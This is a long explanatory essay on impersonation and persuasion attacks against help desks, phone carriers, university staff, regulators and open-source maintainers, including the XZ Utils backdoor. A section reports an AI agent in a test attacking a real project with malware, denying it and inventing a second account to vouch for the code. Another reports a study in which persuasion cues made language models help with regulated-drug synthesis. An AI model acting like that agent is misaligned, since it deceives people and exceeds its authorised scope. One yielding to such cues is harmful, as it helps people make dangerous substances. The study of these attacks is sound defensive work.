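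The prompt on the employee's phone gave no protection because the employee was expecting it. An attacker who has just received a password can type it into the real login page, which sends a genuine prompt to the phone. The prompt confirms that somebody entered the right password, but not that it was the employee.

Five days earlier, ReliaQuest's researchers had publicly warned that the extortion group ShinyHunters was impersonating help desks and IT staff. The company's employees presumably knew more about such calls than most people. ReliaQuest did not say exactly how many employees the attackers called, so we can't calculate a success rate from one success among "several" calls.

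ReliaQuest says the attackers could see the dashboard from which employees open their applications, but couldn't open any applications because they weren't using a device the company trusted. ShinyHunters claimed a larger success and published screenshots that appear to show access to a ReliaQuest login account. The screenshots don't show who is right, since ReliaQuest admits that the attackers saw the dashboard. Each side also has an interest in having its own version believed.

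Impostors often succeed with less preparation. Aliza Johnson, a researcher at Talos, told Help Net Security that the callers in its recent cases seemed to know little about their targets beyond names and e-mail addresses. The callers also knew how IT support usually works, and they persuaded employees to open remote-access sessions. One session ended in a ransomware attack. In another case, the victim called a support number shown in a fake browser warning.

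An employee can guard against such calls with a call-back check, by hanging up and ringing the help desk's number in the staff directory.

Talos also recommends replacing MFA prompts with hardware security keys. A key checks the website's address and won't respond to a copy of the site at a different address, so even an employee who has been fooled can't use it to let the attacker in. But people lose keys as well as phones and then call the help desk, so Talos advises companies to have the help desk verify employees before letting them register a new login method.

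### Checks that do not depend on the story

A help desk has several ways to test a caller's identity without judging how believable the caller sounds.

| Check | What an impostor needs | Difficulty for a real employee |
|---|---|---|
| Security questions | Personal facts, often available online or from stolen data | Small, unless the employee forgets the answers |
| Call-back to a number in the directory | Control of the employee's telephone line | Impossible if the employee has lost that phone |
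| Confirmation by the manager | The manager's cooperation, or control of the manager's account | A wait until the manager is free |
| Visit in person with identification | A convincing face and document, and the nerve to appear | Impractical for people who work far away |
| Delay, with notice to the employee | An employee who misses the notice | Hours or days without access |

A call-back check is quick and usually strong, but the agent has to place the call. Caller ID is poor evidence, because fraudsters can make it show almost any number. Two incoming messages that agree can also mislead. Hurley describes impostors who e-mailed DirecTech, an IT services company, in its chief executive's name and then telephoned. The receptionist was ready to buy the $500 of gift cards they wanted. The e-mails and the call may have seemed to confirm each other, but both came from the same people. DirecTech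 now has a call-back rule requiring employees to verify a caller's identity through an internal, recorded channel.

Calling back a mobile phone is a less reliable check than calling a desk in the company's office. The prescription fraud group described earlier bribed phone company staff to move doctors' numbers to its own phones, and other impostors have talked phone companies into doing the same.

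A manager can recognise an employee's voice and know whether the employee is on holiday, which a help desk agent cannot. But the agent has to contact the manager through the directory, or the impostor can have an accomplice pose as the manager.

A delay protects the account only if the real employee finds out about the request in time. The e-mails in Clorox's procedure went out after the reset, and at the Co-op the attackers needed only about an hour. A notice sent before the reset gives the employee a chance to object. The notice should also go somewhere other than the account's own mailbox, because an impostor who controls the account can delete the message. A copy to the manager avoids this problem.

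Current guidelines from NIST, the American standards agency, no longer accept answers to personal questions as proof of identity. NIST treats account recovery as a separate identity process rather than another login attempt, as Infosecurity Magazine notes. Users can recover an account in other ways, such as with a code they saved in advance or by repeating the original identity check. NIST wrote the guidelines for government services, and private companies are free to ignore them.

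After the attacks on retailers in 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advised organisations to review how their help desks verify staff before resetting passwords, especially for accounts with extensive privileges.

Stricter checks for powerful accounts add inconvenience where a mistake would do the most harm. But they leave other accounts less protected, and the callers in the Talos cases approached all kinds of employees and seemed to want any account that would let them in. ReliaQuest's experience suggests limiting what a stolen login can open. If its report is accurate, the deception of one employee did the company very little harm, because a correct password and an approved prompt were not enough to open anything important.

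Help desks can restore access in stages, much as a doctor might prescribe only a few days' supply of a drug. They can give a caller limited access at first, perhaps enough to read the staff rota, and restore the rest once a manager has confirmed the caller's identity.

### Taking the decision away from the agent

Some people in the security industry argue that help desk agents should not judge identity at all. An article in Infosecurity Magazine bases this argument on improvements in voice imitation, citing an FBI warning that AI-generated voices can sound almost identical to the people they copy. If an impostor can reproduce a colleague's voice and answer questions naturally, training agents to notice a caller who doesn't sound right will become less useful. The article proposes that software block a reset until the caller has proved who they are, whichever agent answers and however busy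 the desk is.

Evidence on how often callers use cloned voices is thin. In a survey of 5,000 adults by the National Cybersecurity Alliance, a non-profit organisation, about 36% said they had received a deepfake telephone or video call. The true figure could be higher, because people miss convincing fakes, or lower, because some mistake an ordinary scam for a fake voice. Mandiant did not consider 2025 a year in which AI directly caused break-ins. But the argument for taking the decision away from agents doesn't depend on cloned voices. The Co-op's attackers had the right answers, and there are no reports that they also needed to imitate a voice.

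The article promotes a product of this kind from Specops, which sells identity checks for help desks. Another article in Infosecurity Magazine, promoting the same product, warns that facts such as an employee number or a manager's name are weak evidence of identity, but then explains that customers can set the product to accept "custom challenge questions". Software set up that way would have made the agents in Clorox's account, who allegedly asked nothing, check the caller's identity, but an impostor with the right answers would have passed the check as easily as he got past the Co-op's agent.

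Most of the other advice and statistics also come from companies with something to sell. Mandiant and CrowdStrike sell protection against intruders, and Cisco, which owns Talos, sells login security. That doesn't make their advice wrong, and NIST and the NCSC, which sell no such products, also want stronger checks. But the vendors' interest in sales is a reason to doubt that they have weighed the trouble for locked-out staff as carefully as the damage from a break-in.

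That burden falls on honest employees who have lost a phone. Someone on a night shift may have no manager to ask, and a remote worker may live hours from the nearest office. Specops says that its product offers more than 15 ways to prove identity and can accommodate people without a mobile device, but someone who has lost a bag containing a phone, a key and an identity card has few of them left. If recovery is too difficult, employees will also look for ways round it, such as sharing passwords with colleagues. How much delay a company should accept depends on how many impostors call and how much damage they could do with each account.

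A fixed rule does make it less awkward for an agent to refuse a caller who claims to be a senior manager. An agent whose software won't continue without verification can apologise and blame the system, whereas one who has discretion must defend the refusal as a personal judgement. Hurley reports that companies now teach employees that they may ask even the chief executive to wait for a call back, which gives a receptionist some of the same protection.

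Somebody still has to deal with employees who can't pass any of the standard checks. If a supervisor can override the software for them, a determined impostor will claim to have lost everything and ask for the supervisor. The company can require two people to approve an override, or insist on a video call with the employee's manager. Either measure makes the deception harder, but in unusual cases people still have to decide whether they believe the caller.

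## Undercover tests of phone companies, offices and government agencies

Researchers who act as impostors can count the refusals that reports of real attacks leave out. They can also make the same request to several agents at one company and see whether they get the same answer.

### Fifty requests to move a phone number

A SIM is the card, or its virtual equivalent, that ties a mobile number to a phone. Customers with a damaged card ask their carrier to move their number to a new card. In a SIM swap attack, an impostor makes the same request for the victim's number. If the agent agrees, the impostor receives the victim's calls and texts, including the one-time codes that banks and other websites send to confirm a login.

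Lee, Kaiser and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study of Wireless Carrier Authentication for SIM Swaps*, tested five American carriers between May and July 2019. They opened ten prepaid accounts with each carrier and used them for at least a week. Research assistants then phoned customer service and asked to move each number to a new SIM card. They all followed the same script, playing an impostor who knew little more than the customer's name and number.

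| Carrier | Numbers moved | What the agent accepted |
|---|---|---|
| AT&T | 10 of 10 | Details of the last payment (8), recent calls (2) |
| T-Mobile | 10 of 10 | Recent calls (10) |
| Verizon | 10 of 10 | Recent calls (9), details of the last payment (1) |
| Tracfone | 6 of 10 | Nothing (6) |
| US Mobile | 3 of 10 | Nothing (3) |

The callers succeeded all 30 times at the three large carriers, mostly because agents followed a weak procedure. The agents accepted answers about the last payment or recent calls. A correct answer to these questions is almost no evidence of who is calling, because an outsider can influence both payments and calls without logging in to the account. An impostor can therefore create the right answer himself instead of having to find it out, as he would with a customer's date of birth.

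In 21 of the 30 successes, the caller got through by naming recent calls, which the assistant knew about from playing both the impostor and the customer. Counting these as successes assumes that a real impostor could have arranged such calls. Lee and colleagues argue that this would have been easy, but they did not try it on real customers.

The callers could not answer any of the questions that Tracfone and US Mobile asked, so agents who followed the procedure would have refused all 20 requests. Nine agents moved the number anyway, and the companies' software allowed it. However, these two carriers relied mainly on personal details that are often public, so an impostor who had looked them up might have succeeded more often than the callers did.

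Some agents also gave away account details before they knew who was calling. One at AT&T revealed the month of a payment, then let the caller guess the day and said whether the guesses were getting closer. US Mobile agents disclosed some or all of a billing or e-mail address in apparently eight of their ten calls. If those were eight separate calls, agents skipped the check or leaked details in at least 15 of the 50 calls. The paper's introduction gives the total as nine, which contradicts its detailed results.

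The callers did not flatter or press anyone, fake their caller ID or ask for a supervisor, so Lee and colleagues regard their success rates as a lower bound for real attackers. That claim is reasonable only for prepaid accounts, which made up about 21% of American mobile connections in late 2019. The researchers could open only one monthly-billed account at each of the three large carriers, and they found tentative signs of stronger checks on those accounts.

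The researchers informed the carriers in July 2019. In September 2019 they asked all five carriers for extra protection on new prepaid accounts, but none had any to offer. In January 2020 T-Mobile told them it had stopped using call records to identify customers, the only change by a carrier that the paper reports.

Of 145 websites Lee and colleagues examined, 17 allowed settings that let anyone who controlled a user's phone number take over the account without a password. The researchers reported these flaws to the companies, but nine of the 17 did not fix them.

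### The American rule on SIM changes

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American phone companies, had long forbidden carriers to rely on biographical or account details to verify callers who asked for a list of past calls. It had no equally specific ban for callers who wanted to take control of a customer's number. An impostor could therefore face a stricter check when requesting a customer's call records than when taking over the number and receiving all future calls.

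The FCC began work on a new rule in September 2021, and its acting chair, Jessica Rosenworcel, cited the Princeton study as a reason. According to Lee and colleagues, she said it had found that "four out of five SIM swap attempts in the United States are successful". That roughly matches the study's 39 successes in 50 attempts, but those attempts all used one scripted request at five chosen carriers. The study did not measure how often criminals try SIM swaps or succeed at them.

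The FCC adopted the rule in November 2023 and explained it in *Protecting Consumers from SIM-Swap and Port-Out Fraud* (2023). Carriers must use a secure method to identify the customer before changing a SIM, and must notify the customer of the request before carrying it out. They must also offer customers a way to lock their accounts against SIM changes and have a process for dealing with callers who fail the check.

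*Privacy of Customer Information*, in the eCFR, the government's online edition of the regulations, forbids carriers to rely on biographical details, account details, recent payments or call records to identify callers. Agents may not see a customer's protected account information until they have identified the caller, so they would have no hints to give. These rules address most of the faults the Princeton callers found.

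The FCC let carriers choose their own secure methods. It noted that the vast majority of SIM changes are legitimate, and that a customer left without service may be unable to reach emergency services. It also worried that a fixed list of methods would go out of date or show criminals what they had to defeat. But the FCC acknowledged that inconsistent practices among carriers leave some customers exposed, and a flexible rule lets some of that inconsistency continue. The ban on specific kinds of evidence should matter more, since all 30 successful calls to the large carriers relied on evidence that the rule excludes.

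Carriers have not yet had to comply with the rule. In July 2024 the FCC postponed every part of it until the White House budget office approved its paperwork requirements, which the FCC estimated would take until late November at the earliest, according to TLP's *FCC Amends SIM Swapping/Port-Out Fraud Compliance Date* (2024). The budget office approved them on 15 January 2025, but the FCC still had to publish a notice, according to Heitmann and Pringle's law-firm client update, *CPNI, Privacy, Cyber Security, and TCPA Update* (2025). As of 4 June 2026, more than two and a half years after the FCC adopted the rule, the regulations still had no compliance date, so nobody can yet tell whether the rule works.

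### Strangers who asked for office keys

The Princeton callers spoke to agents whose job included checking identities. Most employees control access to something, if only their own office, but have no procedure for checking who someone is.

In *The persuasion and security awareness experiment*, Bullée, Montoya, Pieters and colleagues (2015) had 31 people visit 118 employees in their offices and ask for their keys. The researchers had warned a randomly chosen group beforehand about social engineering and how to respond to it. Of the 72 employees who had not been warned, 45 (62.5%) handed over their keys, compared with 17 of the 46 who had (37.0%). The gap of 25.5 points has a standard error of about 9, so the warning very probably helped, but more than a third of the employees who received it still gave a stranger their keys.

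Half the visitors also claimed authority, and this made no significant difference. This experiment had a comparison group, unlike Hofling's study, and its result is a reason not to assume that a title always works. But a title could still have some effect, because with about 60 people hearing each version, the researchers could easily have missed a difference of 10 or 15 percentage points. A claim of authority may also influence university staff less than a doctor's order influences nurses.

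Bullée's thesis, *Experimental social engineering*, covers a larger sample of 162 people. It reports almost the same rate for warned staff (37%) and a slightly lower one for the others (59%). It again finds no effect of authority or of the employee's age or sex.

### A warning that wore off

In *Telephone-based social engineering attacks*, Bullée, Montoya and colleagues tested how long a warning stays effective. Four students telephoned 48 researchers and lecturers at the University of Twente in the Netherlands, claimed that the person's computer had a problem and asked them to install software from an unfamiliar website. Some departments had received a leaflet about telephone scams one week earlier and others two weeks earlier. Staff in these departments also got a card holder printed with a reminder to verify all requests.

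| Warning | Installed the software |
|---|---|
| None, or none remembered | 12 of 26 (46%) |
| One week earlier | 1 of 11 (9%) |
| Two weeks earlier | 6 of 11 (55%) |

On these figures, the warning worked well for a week and not at all after two. But the groups were so small that the two rates would have been almost the same if three more people in the one-week group had installed the software and three fewer in the two-week group. Bullée and colleagues reported that the one-week group differed significantly from each of the others. An exact test, which suits small groups better, gives a p-value of about 0.06 for each comparison, just above the usual cutoff of 0.05.

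The grouping is also a problem, because the researchers counted people as warned only if they remembered the leaflet and put everyone else in the group without a warning. People who remember a leaflet are probably more careful than people who don't, which would make the warning look more effective than it was. This bias can't explain the result after two weeks, though, because everyone in that group remembered the leaflet and more than half of them still installed the software. Perhaps they didn't recognise the call as the kind of thing the leaflet described.

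The thesis reports that 17% of the warned staff complied, compared with 40% of the others, in a test that telephoned 92 people. In CREST's *Psychological manipulation*, a summary of his research, Bullée writes that the benefit of the warning disappeared as more time passed before the attack. He recommends regular training with varied material, because repeating the same message could be counterproductive.

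He also reports a survey in which Dutch academics predicted their own behaviour. None expected to install software for an unknown caller, and 3% expected to hand a stranger their key. In the experiments, 40% of people who had not been warned installed the software, and 59% handed over their key. As in Hofling's study, different people made the predictions and took the test, but the gap is again far too large for that alone to explain.

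### Training at a Californian hospital system

E-mail allows much larger tests. In Bullée's thesis, 593 people received a fake message asking for personal information. The compliance rate was 19.3% for a general version and 28.9% for one that opened with a personal greeting. The greeting raised compliance even though it is hardly evidence of an honest sender, since anyone can look up an employee's name on a university website.

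In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) studied about 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health. Over eight months they sent ten simulated phishing campaigns and randomly assigned employees to different kinds of training or to none. Those assigned training saw the lesson when they clicked on a phishing link. Their failure rate was only about 1.7 percentage points lower than that of the group assigned no training. Employees who had recently completed the compulsory annual security course did no better than those who had taken it long before.

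The content of the message mattered far more than the training. The share of recipients who fell for a message ranged from under 2% to about 30%, depending on the message. Most people who reached a training page closed it within a minute, which helps explain why the training had so little effect.

This trial doesn't contradict Bullée's experiments. He tested people once, soon after a warning, on a request much like the one it described, while the hospital staff faced varied messages over most of a year. Employers care more about the hospital's situation, and the evidence for it is far stronger because the sample is so large. Training of this kind is a weak defence on its own, although neither study tested teaching employees a specific procedure, such as calling back, that they must follow no matter who asks.

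### Invented applicants for military equipment and radioactive material

Officials who grant licences or distribute restricted goods usually have days or weeks to decide, so they avoid much of the pressure that a help-desk agent faces. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, has tested such officials by applying under invented identities.

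*DOD Excess Property* (GAO, 2017) describes an application from a fictitious federal law-enforcement agency to join a Defense Department programme that passes surplus equipment to such agencies. The department accepted the application and handed over more than 100 items worth about $1.2 million, including night-vision goggles, simulated rifles and simulated pipe bombs. The GAO concluded that officials had relied on electronic correspondence without properly verifying that the agency was real. The time available to officials did not help, because they spent it on information that the applicants had supplied.

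This was a single application, so it shows that the deception could work but not how often. In the GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2016), investigators invented three companies and made similar applications for licences to possess radioactive material. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and many state governments issue these licences. Two applications failed and one succeeded.

The reviewers who refused a licence had visited the supposed business and, on closer scrutiny, found reason to doubt it. In the successful case, an official also visited but accepted the company's assurances about how it would prepare the site once it had the licence. The investigators then got sellers to commit to supplying a larger and more dangerous quantity than the licence allowed, though they never took delivery. The GAO recommended that sellers confirm such licences with the regulator, because a buyer's copy is weak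 evidence unless someone checks it against the official record.

All three applications came from fake companies and asked for much the same thing, and granting any of them would have done similar harm. The sites and conversations differed, and three cases are too few to estimate a rate. But the outcome depended on who reviewed the application and how much they relied on the applicant's word.

### How often two gatekeepers disagree

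The compliance gap describes how a cue changes the answer. These tests also show how the answer varies when the request stays the same and only the gatekeeper changes. If k of n gatekeepers grant a request, the share of all possible pairs of gatekeepers who gave different answers is

disagreement = 2k(n − k) / n(n − 1).

It is zero when everybody gives the same answer, and slightly above 50% when a large group splits evenly.

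| Gatekeepers given the same or a similar request | Granted | Pairs that disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| AT&T, T-Mobile and Verizon agents, within each company | 10 of 10 each | 0% |
| Tracfone agents | 6 of 10 | 53% |
| US Mobile agents | 3 of 10 | 47% |
| University staff asked for keys, no warning | 45 of 72 | 48% |
| University staff asked to install software, no warning remembered | 12 of 26 | 52% |
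| Reviewers of radioactive-material applications | 1 of 3 | 67% |

For Tracfone, US Mobile and both groups of university staff, the disagreement is about as high as it can be. An impostor refused by one agent would have had a good chance with the next, which makes repeated attempts worthwhile. These figures are rough because each carrier received only ten calls. Tracfone's result, for example, is compatible with a true grant rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%. Some of the variation may also come from the requesters, since several people made the calls and visits and no two conversations were identical.

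Each gatekeeper faced the request only once, so the tests can't show whether six of the Tracfone agents would always skip the check and the other four never would, or whether every agent skips it about 60% of the time. A company could fix the first problem by retraining or replacing some agents, but the second would require software that blocks the change until the caller passes the check.

The zeros in the table are not reassuring for customers of the large carriers, because those carriers' agents consistently gave the wrong answer. This helped impostors more than inconsistency would have, since they could count on getting through the first time.

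T-Mobile had good checks that did not depend on the caller's word. In all ten calls, its agents asked for the account PIN and then for a one-time code, and the callers failed both. The agents then asked about recent calls and accepted the callers' answers.

Failing a check is evidence that a caller is an impostor. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30% of genuine customers have forgotten their PIN and 99% of impostors don't know it. For a caller who fails, L is 0.30/0.99, or about 0.3, which cuts the odds that the caller is genuine to less than a third of what they were. T-Mobile's agents should have responded by asking for stronger proof than before, but they went on to a weaker question.

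## A software maintainer pressed to share control

Anyone can read and copy the code of an open-source program and suggest changes to it. A maintainer decides which changes go in and publishes the new versions. When a phone company agent gives in to an impostor, one customer loses their phone number, but a maintainer who accepts a malicious change can expose everyone who installs the next version.

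Maintainers also choose who shares the work. They can give another person commit access, which lets that person change the code directly without asking first.

Between 2021 and 2024, a newcomer gained this right over the free compression program XZ Utils and used it to hide a backdoor, a secret way into other people's computers. According to The Intercept (2024), XZ Utils is used by a wide range of Linux software, including some that is essential to secure communication between machines. Lasse Collin, who helped design its file format in the 2000s, maintained it as what he called an "unpaid hobby project".

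### From useful changes to a backdoor

The newcomer, who used the name Jia Tan, sent a small change to the project's mailing list in October 2021 and several more over the following months, according to *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024). The changes seem harmless even in retrospect, and Collin began to accept them.

In April 2022 someone called Jigar Kumar complained that one of Jia Tan's changes had not been merged, although Collin had already accepted four others. In May someone called Dennis Ens asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version of XZ. Collin apologised for being slow, said he had too little time, and mentioned that Jia Tan might take on a bigger role.

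Both accounts then pressed harder. Kumar wrote that the maintainer had lost interest and that nothing would improve until a new one took over. Collin answered that he had not lost interest but that long-term mental health problems and other things had limited what he could do. Ens expressed sympathy, said that "the community desires more", and suggested that Collin hand over part of the work. On 29 June Collin wrote that Jia Tan was "practically a co-maintainer already".

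By the end of 2022 Jia Tan had commit access and received the project's bug reports along with Collin. Jia Tan first published a new version of XZ Utils in March 2023. Jia Tan's February 2024 version contained the backdoor, and so did an update two weeks later.

The backdoor could do little harm until Linux distributions, the organisations that package Linux with thousands of other programs, adopted the new version. Jia Tan e-mailed a developer at Fedora, one of these distributions. In March, accounts with otherwise unknown addresses urged Debian, another distribution, to take the update, and it did so on the 27th.

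Andres Freund, a software developer, discovered the backdoor the next day. In his public warning, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024), he wrote that over several weeks he had noticed remote logins using a lot of processor time and a testing tool reporting errors. He first suspected Debian's copy of the program, then found that the backdoor came from the project itself. He was looking into a technical fault and had no reason to doubt Jia Tan.

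Freund found it early enough to prevent most of the damage. Red Hat, which sponsors Fedora, says the attack affected very few systems, in a small number of leading-edge distributions.

### What is known about the accounts

Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was, or whether one person or several used the name. Collin says on the project's website, Tukaani (2024), that Jia Tan created and signed both releases that contained the backdoor. In an exchange published by Openwall (2024), a computer security project, Freund thought it more likely that Jia Tan was directly involved than that an intruder had taken over Jia Tan's computer, because Jia Tan had discussed the supposed "fixes" on several mailing lists.

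The role of Kumar and Ens is also inferred. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* treats them as probable fakes, invented to push Collin into giving Jia Tan more control. It cites the journalist Brian Krebs, who noted that many of the email addresses involved appeared nowhere else on the internet, even in stolen data. The accounts also stopped writing to the mailing list once Jia Tan had a larger role, as accomplices would, though impatient users who had got what they wanted might have stopped too.

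If the accounts were fakes, then in spring 2022 somebody was already planning to take over the project. If they were genuine, Jia Tan could have started as an honest volunteer, and the early changes don't rule that out. Fakes seem more likely to me, but no published evidence settles the question.

Collin's reasons for sharing control are known only from what he wrote to the mailing list in 2022. He has been writing an article on how the backdoor got into the releases, but says it is taking much longer than he expected.

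### Judging each request alone

Collin had far less reason to be suspicious than Summers, the restaurant manager, because Jia Tan's work on XZ was evidence that Jia Tan would be a good maintainer.

| Request | Good reason to grant it | What it gave Jia Tan |
|---|---|---|
| Accept small changes | They were useful | A record of competent help |
| Speed up the project | Collin agreed that it was slow | A case for a second maintainer |
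| Share control with the most active helper | Collin was short of time, and the helper knew the code | The right to change the code directly |
| Let the new co-maintainer publish releases | Co-maintainers often do | Control over what users installed |
| Adopt the latest version (made to the distributions) | It came from the project's recognised maintainer | A way on to other people's computers |

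Small favours came before larger ones, as in the foot-in-the-door technique, but the early steps here also supplied real evidence. Months of working changes show that a person can do the work. They are weaker evidence of good intentions, because a patient impostor can write good code too.

The public messages contained no request that Collin should plainly have refused. Kumar and Ens were rude or presumptuous, but suggesting that an overworked volunteer share his project is not an attack. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* quotes no message in which Jia Tan asks for control, though Jia Tan and Collin also worked together off the mailing list.

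By 2024 Jia Tan could add code without asking, so Collin was never asked to approve the harmful change and had no chance to refuse it, even if he had judged every request perfectly. A call-back check would not have helped the distributions either, because it would have reached Jia Tan, who really was the co-maintainer of XZ Utils.

The distributions could have refused the new version if they had examined it closely enough to find the backdoor. But Jia Tan had hidden it among test files that reviewers were unlikely to read carefully, and distributions constantly take in new versions of many programs.

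### Judging the whole sequence

Signs that mean little separately can still add up. If they are independent, each one multiplies the odds that the requester is honest by its own ratio L:

odds after all the signs = odds before × L₁ × L₂ × … × Lₙ.

If one in 10,000 volunteers who offer to help run a project is an impostor, the odds that a given volunteer is honest start at 9,999 to 1. A careful observer in 2022 might have noticed four signs: the two people complaining were strangers to the project, they exaggerated, both wanted a new maintainer, and one newcomer stood to gain. If each sign were twice as common with an impostor as with an honest volunteer, L would be 0.5 for each, and together they would divide the odds by 16, to about 625 to 1.

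The observer would have become much more suspicious but would still have thought Jia Tan almost certainly honest. These numbers are made up, and the true effect would probably be smaller because the signs overlap. A colleague who knew the whole public history but had taken no part in it might well have advised Collin to accept the help. That test would have helped Summers more than Collin.

A risk of one in 600 is small when the newcomer gets control of a program with a dozen users, but large when the program is built into many Linux systems. Collin could have accepted Jia Tan's help without relying entirely on Jia Tan's honesty, for example by requiring a second person to check every release before publication. The second person might still have missed a well-hidden backdoor. The checks would also have taken somebody's time, and Collin was sharing control because he was short of time.

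According to Collin's statement, Jia Tan only ever had access to what the project kept on GitHub, a website where programmers store and discuss code. Collin alone controlled the main website and his own copy of the code, which helped him restore the project afterwards. He published clean versions in May 2024.

### An AI agent that invented a reviewer

In July 2026 an AI agent tried to get malicious code into another open-source program, this time in less than two days. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, was running the agent in a hacking exercise. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs with seven models, in which agents had to break into a simulated network. AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the filters that developers use to stop models from being misused for hacking.

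In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's model Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Most came from a single Mythos 5 agent. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) rightly warns that 17 against 2 is "a count, not a rate".

In the most serious attempt, the agent mistakenly believed that a real program called myNetwork was connected to the exercise, and that hiding malware in it would give it access to the simulated network. The agent created a GitHub account and offered the program's maintainer a change that fixed a real bug but also contained malware.

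Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas, came across the change while looking for projects to work on and posted a public warning. Reuters (2026) reports that the agent denied the accusation and created a second account, posing as an engineer in Germany, to agree that the code was clean. The first account then thanked the second for its "independent verification". According to AISI's summary of the model's reasoning, reproduced in Simon Willison's blog post *Incident Report* (2026), the agent had planned to post the second comment a few minutes after the first so that the two would not look coordinated.

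The two comments had one source, as did the impostors' e-mails and phone call to DirecTech, so the second comment added no evidence. The complaints from Kumar and Ens would have the same flaw if one person wrote both, but that is a guess, whereas AISI had records of what its agent did.

### Why the maintainer refused

The maintainer could see a working bug fix from an unfamiliar account, Demir's warning, and two users who contradicted Demir. The agent rewrote its code after the accusation, according to The Hacker News. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) adds that the agent claimed it had accidentally left the malicious code in after private testing. This is hard to reconcile with its other claim, that nothing in the change had ever been harmful. Meanwhile, the agent e-mailed the maintainer under invented identities.

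Demir told Reuters that the two accounts made him wonder whether he was accusing an innocent person. He ran the code in an isolated environment and asked Claude, a chatbot from the company that makes Mythos 5, to help assess it. Both checks supported his suspicion. The maintainer then rejected the change "for security reasons".

AISI's summary credits a human maintainer with catching the code, but the other accounts show that Demir raised the alarm first. Reuters could not reach the maintainer, so nobody outside the project knows whether the maintainer had already noticed the malware or would have without Demir. The refusal may owe more to a bystander's help than to the gatekeeper's vigilance. Rank and Jacobson's nurses, who mostly refused to give the overdose, could also talk to other people before deciding.

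Demir's doubts also suggest that the agent came close to silencing him. AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people's vigilance, and no technical barrier would reliably have stopped a more capable agent.

Collin and the maintainer of myNetwork received different kinds of request. The agent showed the myNetwork maintainer the harmful code, which the maintainer could reject regardless of what anyone said about its author. Collin had to decide whether to trust a person based on their good work, long before there was any harmful code to inspect. Their decisions therefore don't show that one of them was more careful.

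The refusal is also weak evidence about maintainers in general. One refusal in one attempt is compatible with any true refusal rate from about 3% to 100%. AISI did not set out to test maintainers, and it did not choose the target or the approach.

It is also unclear how far the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. In some runs, faulty instructions led agents to believe they could not solve the exercise within its intended limits, but agents also misbehaved in some correctly configured runs. AISI plans an independent review with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Anthropic plans to assess the transcripts itself. Their findings will matter for judging the model, but the maintainer had to respond to the same messages whatever the agent believed.

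The agent had no record of useful work on the project, which made it easier to doubt than Jia Tan. Agents can now build such records quickly. TechNadu's *AI Agent Targets OSS Maintainers with Autonomous Pull Requests, Bypassing Human Detection* (2026) describes one that opened a GitHub account on 1 February 2026 and proposed 103 changes to 95 projects within two weeks. Maintainers accepted several, and the agent cited these as proof of competence when it e-mailed other maintainers to offer its services for pay. Jia Tan's contributions were some evidence of good faith partly because few impostors would spend months on them. If software can produce a similar record in two weeks, L for a history of useful changes moves closer to 1, and maintainers have more reason to check a trusted contributor's releases too.

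## Language models under the same persuasion

In the myNetwork case, the AI model was the impostor. Models also act as gatekeepers, and they are much easier to test than people because a researcher can put the same request to a model thousands of times, changing only one cue.

### 126,000 requests for controlled drugs

In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (PNAS, May 2026), Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues tried tactics known to work on people. They took seven principles of persuasion from a popular book by the psychologist Robert Cialdini, a co-author of the study.

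The team tested Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, which are among the smaller models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. All three can reason through a problem in writing before they answer. Every conversation ended with a request for help in making one of six regulated substances: a steroid, an opioid, a stimulant, two kinds of sedative and a chemical used to make other drugs. For each principle the researchers wrote a matched pair, with one version that used the principle and another of similar length, tone and context that did not. They ran 500 conversations for every combination:

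3 models × 6 substances × 7 principles × 2 versions × 500 = 126,000.

Compliance rose from 35.3% without the persuasion cue to 51.3% with it, a gap of 16 points. The last column of the table gives the gaps for a request to insult the user, taken from the team's pilot, *Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025).

| Principle | Cue | Without cue | With cue | Gap | Gap in pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
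| Commitment | The model has just answered an easier request | 47% | 83% | 36 points | 81 points |
| Unity | The person asking is family | 23% | 45% | 22 points | 45 points |
| Social proof | Other people do this | 57% | 76% | 19 points | 6 points |
| Authority | An expert is asking | 25% | 35% | 10 points | 40 points |
| Scarcity | Time is short | 54% | 63% | 9 points | 72 points |
| Liking | The user praises the model | 19% | 26% | 7 points | 22 points |
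| Reciprocity | The user has done the model a favour | 24% | 31% | 7 points | 11 points |

Compliance rose for all 21 combinations of model and principle, and the rise was statistically significant for 19 of them. In one of the most striking results, Claude Haiku 4.5 helped with the steroid in 6% of conversations when a stranger asked and 66% when "your sister" did, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine.

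The pilot used GPT-4o mini, an older model that does not reason before answering. In 28,000 conversations, which included requests for insults and requests about a restricted drug, compliance rose from 33% to 72% with persuasion cues. The much smaller gap in the main study may mean that newer models are harder to persuade. But insulting a user who asks for it is also much milder than explaining how to make an opioid, and the researchers had changed the wording of the cues.

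Newer models often hedge, so Meincke and colleagues scored replies as refusals, partial answers that named ingredients but withheld details such as quantities, or full answers that included those details. The overall rates seem to count partial answers as compliance, since *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails* (Dolan, 2026) describes them as the share of conversations in which the models complied "in some capacity". Some of the rise may therefore come from answers too vague to be much use. The scale also measures only how specific a recipe is, not whether it would work.

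Another language model scored the conversations. Two people independently rated a sample of 70, and their scores correlated with the model's at about 0.73, where 1 would be perfect. With a sample this small, the true correlation could plausibly be from about 0.6 to 0.8. The judging model evidently made some mistakes, but if it made them equally often for both versions of a request, they would tend to shrink the gap between the versions rather than create one.

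### What the gaps measure

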